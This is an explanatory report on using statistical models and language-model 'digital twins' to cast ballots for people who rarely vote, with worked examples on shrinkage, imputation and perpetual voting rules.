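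The number of answers the agent needs depends heavily on how consistent the voter is. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2023) measures consistency with a number β, which is 0 if the answers are coin flips and grows as utility determines more of them. The table applies the paper's formulas to five features (d = 5) and a target error ε of 0.1. The error is the distance between the true and estimated lists of weights after both are rescaled to length one.

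| Consistency β | Answers needed, roughly | With d = 5 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | d/(β²ε²) | 2,000 |
| 1 | d/(βε²) | 500 |
| 5 | d/(βε²) | 100 |
| 10 or more | d/ε | 50 |

The formulas leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so the ratios between rows are more informative than the totals. If each ballot provides five answers, 50 answers take ten ballots, which a voter who misses 90% of votes casts over 100 votes. For the same voter, 500 answers take 1,000 votes. Shah and colleagues simulate voters with a noise scale of only 0.01, so these voters probably belong in the bottom row, where learning is easiest.

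An agent that could choose its questions would need fewer answers than one learning from past ballots, which cover only what was on the agenda. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gives a minimum on the order of d · log(1/ε) answers when the agent can choose. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a linear model needs few comparisons in principle but significantly more than the number of parameters plus one in practice. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) shows that the agent needs more answers to tell whether a person likes or dislikes a feature if the person cares about it only slightly. However, a mistake about such a feature changes few ballots.

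### Why short records give unstable estimates

These results apply to records of a reasonable length. With very few ballots, maximum likelihood can fail because the data may be "separated", meaning that some combination of features perfectly divides the approved options from the rejected ones. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) cites a 1984 proof by Albert and Anderson that, in ordinary logistic regression, at least one estimate is infinite if and only if the data are separated. The fitting program then keeps increasing the weights to improve the fit, and where it stops depends on the software.

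If the weights must sum to one, they can't grow without limit. In a model that also estimates the noise scale, the estimated noise shrinks towards zero instead, and the agent concludes that Anna never makes mistakes. All the weights that fit her record are then equally good, which in the park and clinic example means every w between 0.25 and 0.545.

Separation is very common in short records. An ordinary logistic regression with five features and a threshold can separate almost any set of five answers, so one ballot is nearly always too little data. In simulations from *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), a paper on statistics for dose-finding trials, 18% of samples with 49 observations were completely separated, compared with 3.4% of samples with 98 observations and none with 490.

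Estimates from small samples are also too extreme on average, which would make an agent too sure of its predictions. With six to ten events per feature, van Smeden and colleagues found that maximum likelihood overstated effects by an average of about 8%, and by 31% in the worst case, even after they removed separated samples. Firth's correction, a standard remedy that penalises extreme estimates, cut the average overstatement to 0.4%. However, *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* advises against both maximum likelihood and Firth's correction when there are fewer than ten events and the characteristic of interest is rare, as it would be if Anna had seen only one or two proposals that raised taxes.

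Baharav and colleagues use another common penalty, which pulls every weight towards zero. This is mathematically the same as having the agent assume, before it sees any ballots, that the weights are probably small. Such an assumption is called a prior. A prior makes the estimate stable, but with few ballots it can also determine how the agent votes. If the agent initially treats every value of w between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after Anna's choices of the park and the clinic it estimates a 60% chance that she prefers the playground. If it initially assumes that w is between 0.4 and 0.6, the same two choices lead it to estimate an 80% chance that she prefers the library.

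### Inconsistent and changing preferences

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked 404 people to choose between hypothetical kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up repeatedly. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, so even a perfect model of them could match only 80% to 94% of their answers. If the same rates held for choices in general, β would be very roughly between 2 and 9. That would put people in the middle rows of the table above, while the simulated voters are in the bottom row.

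*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) presented people with the same comparisons on ten occasions over two weeks. Their answers were less stable when a comparison involved more trade-offs and when they found the choice more difficult. Difficult choices are often between options of similar utility, where the agent most needs precise weights and the person's answers help it least.

Some of this inconsistency is real change. Keswani and colleagues fitted separate models to each person and found error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. For the least stable group, models trained on one session also tended to become less accurate the further ahead they predicted. All this happened within two weeks. In a town that votes monthly, a resident who is absent 98% of the time casts about one ballot every four years. The agent can give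 recent ballots more weight, but then it learns less from the older ones, and it already has too few.

The agent also can't determine which changes to follow. Some participants came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show whether these participants were tired or had settled on what they really thought.

### Missing features and narrow agendas

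More ballots won't fix a model that leaves out something Anna cares about. Suppose she favours projects near her home, but the agent's model includes only cost-effectiveness and feasibility. If distance is unrelated to those features, her choices look noisier, and the agent needs more ballots to learn the other weights. If projects near her home also tend to be cheap, the agent will infer that she likes cheap projects. Further ballots will make it more confident of this, and it will vote wrongly when a cheap project comes up across town.

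In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who decide by a short series of yes-or-no tests instead of weighing features. A linear model could at best approximate these people's decisions, and its error stayed relatively high. Designers can add features to avoid this problem, but each one adds a weight to estimate. In the bound from Ge and colleagues, doubling the number of features roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed to reach the same error.

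The agenda matters as much as the number of ballots. Ge and colleagues prove that without noise, the agent can learn nothing about the weights from some agendas, however long they run. In their example, every choice includes one option that is better on every feature. Anyone with non-negative weights picks that option, so all such weights fit equally well. The agent would predict these choices perfectly, so its ignorance of the weights might not show until the first vote with a real trade-off. Noise can help here. If people slip more often when two options are close in utility, the agent can learn something about the weights from how often they do, provided that the logistic model is right and the agent sees many slips.

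A milder version of the problem arises when two features always occur together. If every cost-effective project on past agendas was also feasible, an agent can't tell from Anna's ballots which of the two she cared about. Selective voting similarly limits what the agent can learn. If it has seen only Anna's votes on housing, it knows little about her views on parks.

### People who have never voted

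If Anna has never voted, the log-likelihood has no terms, so every set of weights and every threshold fits equally well. A program will still return an estimate, usually its starting point, such as a weight of 0.2 on each of five features.

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, put the same point in terms of Bayes' rule:

p(w | ballots) ∝ p(ballots | w) · p(w)

After seeing some ballots, the agent gives each set of weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times the probability of those ballots under those weights. With no ballots, the agent has only the prior. Arcanjo and colleagues describe the usual "uninformed" prior, which centres every weight on zero and contains no information about the individual. Before seeing any ballots, an agent with this prior gives each of two options a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever they are.

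The estimator that Shah and colleagues use assumes slightly more, because its weights can't be negative. An agent for someone who has never voted therefore assumes that they prefer a higher score on every feature. That is reasonable for feasibility, but not for road spending, which some people want less of. The starting threshold has an even larger effect. At 0 the agent approves almost everything, and at 1 it approves almost nothing, which brings back the empty ballot.

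Agents that start from the same assumption about voters' preferences cast the same ballot for everyone who has never voted. If each person had a 98% chance of missing any given vote, more than a third of the electorate would still never have voted after 50 votes.

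## Filling gaps with other voters' answers and language-model predictions

When an agent has few ballots from Anna, it can use other people's ballots to estimate her preferences, which statisticians call pooling. If most residents of her town like libraries, guessing that she does too is better than starting with equal weights on every feature. A language model can also supply a first guess, because it has learned from text written by many people.

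### How much weight Anna's own record gets

Suppose the agent wants to know how often Anna would approve a new cycle lane. It can look at the share of cycle lanes she has approved so far and at the average share among all residents. The standard way to combine them is

estimate = n/(n + k) × own record + k/(n + k) × group average

where n is the number of ballots Anna has cast on cycle lanes. The constant k compares the noise in a single ballot with the real differences between people.

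The formula comes from weighting each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Let a be the variance of a single ballot around Anna's true approval rate, and b the variance of true approval rates across residents. The average of n ballots has variance a/n, so its precision is n/a. The group average differs from Anna's true rate with variance b, so its precision is 1/b. Her own record's share of the total weight is therefore (n/a) / (n/a + 1/b), which simplifies to n/(n + a/b), so k is a/b. This has the same form as the model by Chen and colleagues described earlier, with the group average as the prior.

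The more people differ, the larger b is and the smaller k is, so the agent shifts sooner from relying on the group to relying on Anna's own ballots. The table uses k = 10 and assumes that residents approve 30% of cycle lanes on average, that Anna would approve 80%, and that her ballots so far reflect this.

| Ballots Anna has cast | Weight on her own record | Estimated chance that she approves |
|---|---|---|
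| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 17% | 38% |
| 5 | 33% | 47% |
| 10 | 50% | 55% |
| 40 | 80% | 70% |

An agent that votes yes when the estimate is above 50% would need seven such ballots before it voted as Anna usually would. If she misses 90% of votes, collecting seven ballots from her takes about 70 votes on cycle lanes. If she never votes, her agent opposes every cycle lane, because most voters do. Statisticians call the formula shrinkage because it moves each person's estimate towards the average. It has the largest effect on people who have unusual preferences and rarely vote.

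Pooling also makes the predicted ballots more uniform than the ones people would cast themselves. Every resident who has never voted gets the same estimated 30% chance of voting yes, so their agents all vote no, even though about 30% of these residents would be expected to vote yes. An agent could instead vote yes at random 30% of the time, which would keep the total about right. But it would then match the ballot of someone with average views only 58% of the time, compared with 70% if it always voted no.

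### Groups and hidden camps

The agent can replace the town's average with the average of people who resemble Anna, such as parents or residents of her street. This helps if the group's members agree with each other more than with everyone else. But a small group has few ballots, so its average is noisy. Shah and colleagues also warn that demographic similarity may not reliably predict how people vote.

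Ballots may show which voters have similar preferences. Suppose the town has two camps. Keen cyclists are 7% of residents and approve 80% of cycle lanes, while the other 93% of residents approve 26%. The average is still about 30% and k is still about 10. Anna has approved four cycle lanes and rejected one, so the shrinkage formula gives 47% and her agent votes no. An agent that knows about the two camps can make a better prediction. A keen cyclist is about 24 times as likely as another resident to vote the way Anna has. This gives a 65% chance that she is a keen cyclist and a 61% chance that she approves the next lane, so the agent votes yes. If she had cast no ballots, the agent would still assume she belonged to the larger camp.

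Matrix factorisation finds such patterns without anyone naming the camps. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each proposal, and most cells are empty. The program gives person i a short list of numbers, pᵢ, and proposal j a list of the same length, qⱼ. It predicts the vote as

bⱼ + pᵢ · qⱼ

where bⱼ is the average vote on the proposal and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose yes counts as +1 and no as −1, each list has one number, and the town is evenly split on a cycle lane. If Anna's number is 1, Ben's is −1 and the cycle lane's is 0.5, the program predicts 0.5 for Anna, which is a yes, and −0.5 for Ben, which is a no.

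The program chooses the numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (vᵢⱼ − bⱼ − pᵢ · qⱼ)² + c × (Σ |pᵢ|² + Σ |qⱼ|²)

The first part adds up the squared errors over the votes people actually cast. The second part penalises large numbers, which does much the same job as k. The program infers which features matter from who votes with whom, so nobody has to specify them. For example, if Anna favours projects near her home, she will tend to vote with her neighbours, and the program can pick up this pattern without being given distances.

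If Anna has never voted, her list of numbers affects only the penalty. The penalty is smallest when all her numbers are zero, so the program sets them to zero and predicts the average vote on every proposal. Recommendation-system engineers call this the cold-start problem. It also affects new proposals, because the program has no data on a proposal until somebody votes on it. An artificial delegate could wait until the other ballots are in, if the voting system lets it see them.

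### How consultation platforms fill in missing votes

Online consultations already estimate missing votes, because no participant has time to read thousands of proposals. Polis, which Taiwan used when drawing up rules for Uber and taxis, fills each gap with the average vote on that proposal before sorting participants into opinion groups. Remesh, which the United Nations has used in peace-building, estimates missing votes by combining learned lists of numbers with a language model's analysis of the proposals.

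Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, compared several methods of inferring preferences on four consultations in 22 languages. About 90,000 participants cast a million votes, roughly 11 each. Methods with similar accuracy on individual votes differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of opinion.

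An example from Lequeu and colleagues shows how accuracy scores can miss distortions in a model's predictions. One group supports the first of two proposals and opposes the second, and another group does the reverse. A model that predicts 50% support for everything is equally wrong about both groups, but it makes them look identical when their disagreement was the consultation's main finding. In another example, a model gets 75% of the missing votes right but cuts a popular proposal's approval from 80% to 40%.

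One test checks whether a proposal's approval rate, after the model fills the gaps, stays within the margin of error of the votes people cast. This check is sensible if missing votes resemble recorded ones, but if absent people think differently, a model that predicted their votes correctly could fail it. Another test checks whether opinion groups persist after the gaps are filled. It covers only participants who gave at least ten opinions, which leaves out the people for whom the model has to guess the most votes.

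### Imputation in real elections

Doucette, Larson and Cohen (2015), in *Conventional Machine Learning for Social Choice*, also tested pooling on incomplete ranked ballots. They trained a program to predict a voter's second choice from the first, then the third from the first two, and so on. At each step, the program learned from voters who had filled in that rank.

The researchers used 11 elections: seven for the leader of Debian, a free software project, one for its logo, and three in Irish constituencies in the 2002 general election. They kept only the complete ballots from each election, so that they knew the true result. They then deleted lower choices at random, matching how often real voters had left them blank, and repeated this 100 times. After the program filled in the gaps, they counted the ballots with Borda's rule, which gives a candidate more points for a higher place on each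 ballot.

In five elections, no way of filling the gaps could have changed the winner. In five of the other six, the program found the right winner every time. In the sixth, Debian's 2007 election, it chose the runner-up in about a quarter of the runs. The margin there was so small that swapping two neighbouring candidates on about ten ballots would have closed it. The program also did well in Dublin North, which had 12 candidates and only about 40% of the possible rankings.

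The main rival method, minimax regret, picks the candidate who would do least badly if the gaps turned out as unfavourably as possible. It consistently chose the wrong winner in two of the Irish constituencies but got Debian's 2007 election right. It also reproduced the full order of candidates better than the program did in two Irish constituencies, where few voters had ranked the less popular candidates, so the program had little to learn from. *Social Choice for Partial Preferences Using Imputation* (Doucette, 2016) extended the tests to more than 50,000 decision problems generated from real election data, and found that a new method designed specifically for preferences did better than conventional machine learning.

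These results are weak evidence about people who never vote. Every ballot in the 2015 tests ranked at least one candidate, and a first choice often reveals a lot about a voter's other preferences. In a national election, someone who ranks communists above socialists above centrists probably ranks conservatives lower still. Doucette and colleagues also assumed that the chance of leaving places blank did not depend on which candidates would have filled them.

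They proved that every program of this kind amounts to a voting rule. The voters who complete their ballots in effect hold a second vote on what everyone else would have said, so a voter can try to change other people's predicted choices by misreporting their own. The fewer people who complete a ballot, the more each of them can influence the predictions.

### When the pool contains only voters

Pooling assumes that the people in the pool resemble the people outside it. They don't in the second version of the earlier library and playground example, where 400 of the town's 500 parents want the playground but only 20 of the 50 parents who vote choose it.

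Agents that pool parents' ballots therefore estimate 40% support for the playground among parents and vote for the library on behalf of all 450 absent parents. But 380 of those parents wanted the playground, so the agents are wrong about 84% of them. Support for the playground among other voters is 30%, so agents for the absent non-parents also choose the library. The playground gets 95 votes out of 1,000, although 550 residents wanted it.

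More ballots from the same kinds of voters would make the pool's average more precise, but would not remove its bias toward people who vote. The resulting error in a person's estimate is k/(n + k) times the gap between the pool's average and the average among people like them, so it is largest for those who have never voted.

The value of k can also be wrong. If regular voters are unusually alike, people seem to differ less than they do, and k comes out too large. The agent then gives too little weight to an unusual person's few ballots. Adding predicted ballots to the pool as if people had cast them could make this worse. In the example, the next round of agents would learn from 700 extra votes for the library.

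Even a very small survey of absent people would help. If the town reached 20 absent parents chosen at random, about 17 would say they wanted the playground. The agents would learn more from those answers than from thousands more ballots from regular voters.

### A language model as the first guess

A language model's initial prediction does not depend on who votes in the town. Because the model was trained on a great deal of political argument, it can predict opinions on a new proposal from its wording before anyone has voted. Matrix factorisation can do that only if it also has a description of the proposal. But people who write online are not a random sample either, and companies train their models further, which can shift the opinions the models express. A model may therefore predict graduates' views on cycle lanes much better than the views of people who never post anything.

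*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* is the most direct test of this approach on policy choices. Its data came from Brazucracia, a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential campaign. The site listed 67 policy proposals, most from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Volunteers saw two proposals at a time and picked the one they preferred. The study used 8,719 choices by 267 people, or about 33 each.

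Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo described each participant to the models by age, sex, education, political orientation, location and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. They fine-tuned (further trained) six existing models on the choices of half the participants, then used each model to predict the choices of the other half. The models were given none of the second group's choices, so the test resembles the case of a person who has never voted but whose demographic details the agent knows.

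LLaMA-2 predicted correctly 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon about 70% of the time. BERT, an older and smaller model used as a benchmark, was correct 50.8% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be. All of these models are several generations old, and newer ones might do better.

### Compared with party lines

The study compared six models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose what is in Lula's programme and conservatives always choose what is in Bolsonaro's. It tested each model on four kinds of choice, defined by the person's orientation and whose proposal they picked, and the models beat the rule in 21 of the 24 comparisons. When people on the left picked proposals from Lula's programme, every model predicted at least 80% of the choices, compared with 71% for the rule. The three exceptions all came when people on the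 left picked a proposal from Bolsonaro's programme. When both proposals came from the same programme, the rule could not make a prediction, and the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

The models had therefore learned something beyond party lines, but not necessarily about individuals. Some proposals are popular with nearly everyone, so a model that had learned only which proposals people generally like would also beat the bundle rule. The study did not compare its models with predictions based on popularity alone. The models' estimates for the whole group hardly changed with different sets of demographic details, which suggests that general popularity explains a good part of the result.

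All six models predicted left-wing participants better than conservatives or centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree, even though Gudiño and colleagues had balanced the numbers in each group for these comparisons. Four of the models, including LLaMA-2, also gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the two proposals swapped places, which makes their predictions hard to defend as a voter's opinion.

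### Predicting the whole group in Brazil

For the group as a whole, the study measured how often each proposal won when it appeared in a pair. With a 5% sample, adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants to the real choices of about 13 people improved the fit by 45 points, as described in the first section. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points, because the sample alone was already fairly good.

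The gain was larger when GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted further choices for people who had already made some. Gudiño and colleagues suggest this is because the model then had some of each person's own choices as well as their demographic details. Fine-tuning also worked better than giving the model a summary of what the person's preferred candidate proposed.

These results come from 267 volunteers, more of them on the left than on the right, and are not presented as findings about Brazilians in general. The sample was also drawn at random from people who had all taken part, whereas the people who vote in an election with 5% turnout choose themselves. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis repeats the study as its first chapter, with the same data and models, so it is not a second test.

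### Representatives in a written discussion

Jarrett and colleagues judge agents by the outcome they bring about, as the first section explained. If M is a decision procedure and Q a way of scoring outcomes for the participants, the agents' error is

the maximum over M and Q of | expected Q with the real people − expected Q with the agents |

They also define a third standard, stricter than this one but looser than perfect cloning, which requires agents to match the effect of each step on the discussion. They prove that agents that meet one standard also meet any looser one.

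In the experiment, each group discussed a question such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. Every participant wrote an opinion. A language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants critiqued it, and the mediator revised it. The agents replaced participants only in writing the critiques. Jarrett and colleagues trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to make the real critiques as probable as possible. The data covered 2,290 participants and 1,662 discussions, and no person or question in the test appeared in the training data.

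When critiques from untrained models replaced those of one participant or the whole group, the final statement suited the replaced participants significantly worse. Using trained models caused little or no loss. However, another language model estimated how much each person would agree with the statement, and the participants themselves were not asked. The experiment also used only one mediator and one way of scoring outcomes, whereas the definition is based on the worst case over many.

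Replacing one person is a particularly weak test of an agent. When Jarrett and colleagues had a separate model compare the final statements, it made little difference which agent had replaced a single participant. They attributed this to the mediator, which tended to disregard unusual critiques. An agent can therefore pass the test because the procedure would have ignored the person it replaced. The choice of agent mattered much more when agents replaced the whole group, and the larger trained model did best.

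The agents also had much more information than an artificial delegate would have about a rare voter. They always had the person's own opinion on the question under discussion. The best version also had the person's opinions and critiques from other discussions, and adding demographic details to these made hardly any difference. Versions that added only demographic details did much worse, as did versions that added only how strongly the person had agreed or disagreed on other questions. This is discouraging for learning from ballots, which record agreement and disagreement without reasons, although predicting a written critique is a different task from predicting a vote.

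### Digital twins of real people

Since 2024, researchers have built many digital twins by giving a language model information about a real person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or views on hiring by algorithm. They gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, and the same people then answered the new studies' questions.

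The table shows accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers predict which people give higher answers than others.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
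|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the twins 500 answers did not make them significantly more accurate than giving them only demographic details (the difference was 0.002), but it did raise the correlation. An example from Peng and colleagues shows how this can happen. Two people with the same demographic details answer 2 and 4. The demographic twins predict 3 for both, while the twins with 500 answers predict 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are off by one on average, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. On a yes-or-no ballot, the right order isn't enough to tell a yes voter from a no voter if both predictions fall on the same side of the cutoff.

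Peng and colleagues describe the language model without personal data as a prior, and find that twins stay too close to it. The twins' answers were closer to that model's answers than to those of the people they represented, and varied less than the people's answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. In the shrinkage formula, this corresponds to a very large k, since 500 relevant answers would get 98% of the weight if k were 10. However, most of the 500 answers came from personality and reasoning tests, so few may have been relevant to any given question. Similarly, Low and colleagues found that opinions agents wrote from general memory in HABERMOLT were unusually alike.

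Correlations were lower on political questions than on others. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. Using newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, changed the results little, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232. The twins estimated the average opinion about as well as a random sample of eight to ten people would.

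### A more favourable result

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger benefit from personal data. An AI interviewer talked for about two hours each with 1,052 Americans, who also filled in surveys. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The table shows how often each method picked the person's exact answer.

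| Method | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Language model with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model with both | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other people's answers | 72.6% |
| Smaller language model, also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
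| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic details were only about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, so giving a language model just Anna's age, education and party would hardly help it predict her answers. With the interview and survey, the model closed about two thirds of the gap between how often that guess was right and how consistently people repeated their own answers.

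The decision trees are an ordinary form of pooling. They used a person's demographic details and other survey answers, and learned from how other people had answered the question being predicted. They did as well as the language model given both kinds of data, so simple pooling may be enough when hundreds of people have already voted on a proposal. The language model has an advantage when a proposal is new, because it doesn't need anyone else's answers to the question.

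The two studies' results differ partly because they measure accuracy differently. If people tend to answer near the middle of a scale, a twin that always does the same will usually be close, so personal data can do little to improve accuracy as Peng and colleagues measured it. The relevance of the data probably matters more. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview or with each other, but people had still talked at length about their lives and social issues before the model predicted their social attitudes. When the same model predicted their choices in economic games with real money, the interviews and surveys did not help.

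### How accuracy changes with more personal data

Several evaluations from 2026 found little or no gain from simply adding data. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports an analysis by Florès of twins from the collection Peng and colleagues used. Accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. The sample was too small to rule out a gain in correlation.

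*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models fill in personality questionnaires based on people's writing. The models often had a low average error because they stayed close to what most people answer. Only GPT-4 showed convincing signs of tailoring its predictions to the person, and only for some traits. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the effect of a longer description depended on the model. Qwen3.8 reproduced a human result worse when given a summary of the person than when given only their political party, while GPT-5.4 did best with the summary.

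The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that interviews generally predicted reactions to advertisements better than demographic details did, but interviews with AI follow-up questions predicted these reactions no better than a fixed list of questions. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), one of two models did better with survey answers sorted into background, ways of deciding and priorities than with a free-form summary of the same answers at equal length.

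Most of this research concerns people who have given hours of answers, far more data than someone who rarely votes leaves. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that the best-known twins rely on data that researchers collected specifically to build them.

*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) comes closer to this situation. It predicted how effective people would find a message and found that accuracy stayed about the same with as few as one to seven earlier ratings per person. This could mean that a handful of ratings is enough, or equally that the ratings added little and the model relied on general assumptions about people. A test for artificial delegates would have to compare the model's predictions with and without Anna's ballots, on votes where she disagrees with the majority.

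## Repeated votes with artificial delegates as absence rises

A missing ballot can affect later votes too. Some voting rules give more weight to people who have often lost in the past. Under such a rule, the ballot an agent casts for Anna today also changes how much her vote will count next month. Shah and colleagues mainly used rules of this kind in their simulation.

### Fairness over a series of votes

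*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) introduced the idea with five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. If the majority decides each week, they eat French food every time, although it would be fairer to have Indian food 40% of the time. The friends could agree on that split, but this gets harder when the options and people's preferences change from one vote to the next. A perpetual voting rule chooses each winner from the current ballots and the history of past votes, without knowing what will come up later.

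Shah and colleagues compared four voting rules, all with approval ballots. The baseline, Approval Voting, picks the option with the most approvals, regardless of earlier rounds.

Perpetual Consensus gives every voter a weight, which starts at 1. The option whose supporters have the largest total weight wins. Everyone's weight then rises by 1, and the winner's supporters share a cost of n equally, where n is the number of voters. For each supporter,

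new weight = old weight + 1 − n / (number of supporters)

Weights can become negative. A voter whose weight is zero or less has no say and pays nothing until the weight recovers.

Perpetual Phragmén also makes supporters share a cost but goes easier on those who have already paid a lot. Lackner and Maly (2023), in *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting*, adapted it from a nineteenth-century method for electing the Swedish parliament. Each decision creates one unit of "load". The score of an option is

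s = the minimum, over groups S of its supporters, of (1 + total load of S) / |S|

The option with the lowest score wins, and everyone in the group S that produced this score then has a load of s. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, compare this to pouring a unit of water over columns of different heights. The water fills the space above the lowest columns first, and the score is the final water level. In a four-voter example from Lackner and Maly, Approval Voting picks the same option four times in a row, and one voter never approves the result. Perpetual Phragmén switches to another option in the second round, and after three rounds all four voters have the same load.

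Perpetual Quota compares how often each voter has approved the winner with how often they should have. A voter's support in a round is the share of the electorate that approves the most popular option on that voter's ballot. The voter's quota is the sum of these shares so far. If Anna's support is 30% in each of ten rounds, her quota is 3. The weight of her vote is her quota minus the number of past winners she approved, or zero if she has approved more winners than her quota.

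These rules differ in how long they can leave a voter unsatisfied. Lackner and Maly prove that, with 20 voters, Perpetual Phragmén ends any losing streak before it reaches 39 rounds. For the same number of voters, Lackner proves a limit of 115 rounds for Perpetual Consensus, and shows that Approval Voting and Perpetual Quota have no limit. The proofs assume that every voter approves something in every round, so they don't cover absent voters.

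### What an empty ballot does to the rules

Suppose five neighbours vote every month on how to spend a shared fund. Anna and Ben always want books, while Clara, David and Eva always want play equipment. The table shows three months under Perpetual Consensus, first with everyone voting and then with Anna away and an empty ballot in her place.

| Month | Weight for books | Weight for play equipment | Winner | Anna's new weight | Ben's new weight | New weight of each of the others |
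|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all vote | 2 | 3 | play equipment | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 2, all vote | 4 | 1 | books | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 3, all vote | 1 | 4 | play equipment | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1, Anna away | 1 | 3 | play equipment | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 2, Anna away | 2 | 1 | books | 3 | −2 | 1.33 |
| 3, Anna away | 0 | 4 | play equipment | 4 | −1 | 0.67 |

Anna's absence changes the weights but not the winners. When books win in the second month, Anna and Ben would normally each have 2.5 deducted from their weights. With Anna away, the full 5 is deducted from Ben's weight, and hers rises as if she had lost. If she came back in the fourth month and asked for something all four neighbours opposed, she would win by 4 to 2, because Ben's vote would not count. Had she voted throughout, she would have lost by 1.5 to 3.5. An agent that predicted her ballots correctly would keep the weights as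 they are in the first three rows.

Perpetual Phragmén has a similar flaw. Absent voters take on no load, so they return with an advantage over people who voted every time. In this example, Anna's load after three months would be 0 instead of 0.5.

Perpetual Quota has the opposite problem. An empty ballot has no support, so Anna's quota stops growing while she is away, and she gets no credit for results she would have disliked. Her absence also lowers other people's quotas. If 12 of 20 voters are away and six of the remaining eight agree on an option, their support is only 6/20, or 30%. Shah and colleagues correct this by dividing by the number of people present, which gives 75%, but the absent voters' own quotas still don't grow.

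Empty ballots also give people a reason to stay away. Lackner points out that if an option is certain to win, its supporters do better to abstain and let others lose voting weight for it. In the third month, play equipment would win without Clara by 2.67 to 1. If she stayed at home, she would start the fourth month with a weight of 2.33 instead of 0.67, while David and Eva would each fall to −0.17. An agent that always votes for absent people removes this advantage. Letting people switch their agent off, which seems necessary for those who abstain in protest, would bring it back.

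Even when everyone is present, voters can gain by casting dishonest ballots. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule for such a series of votes can prevent this. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) cites a result showing that Approval Voting does prevent it, but Approval Voting does nothing for minorities.

### How the study measures fairness

Shah and colleagues use three fairness measures from Lackner. One, the longest dry spell, is the most rounds in a row in which a voter approved none of the winners. The formula in their paper gives a value one higher than this, which doesn't affect comparisons.

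The Gini coefficient of influence measures how unequally voters shape the results. A voter's influence is

infl = Σ 1 / (number of voters who approved the winner)

where the sum runs over the rounds in which the voter approved the winner. If a is the average influence and N the number of voters, the coefficient is

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |inflᵢ − inflⱼ| / (2aN²)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has equal influence and approaches 1 as one person takes all the influence. If everyone voted in all five months, Perpetual Consensus would choose play equipment three times and books twice. Clara, David and Eva would each have an influence of 3 × 1/3 = 1, and Anna and Ben would each have 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the coefficient would be 0. Approval Voting would choose play equipment every time, and the coefficient would be 0.4.

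The Gini coefficient can be low even when most voters dislike every result. In an example from Lackner, a different voter each round wants the first option and everyone else wants the second. If the first option wins every round until each voter has had a turn, everyone has equal influence and the coefficient is 0, but with 20 voters, 19 would dislike each result.

Quota compliance is the share of cases, counting every voter in every round, in which

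⌊quota⌋ ≤ number of winners approved so far ≤ ⌈quota⌉

The brackets mean rounding down and up. After five months of Approval Voting, Anna and Ben would each have a quota of 2 but no wins, while the other three would each have a quota of 3 and five wins, so nobody would comply.

### The simulated electorate

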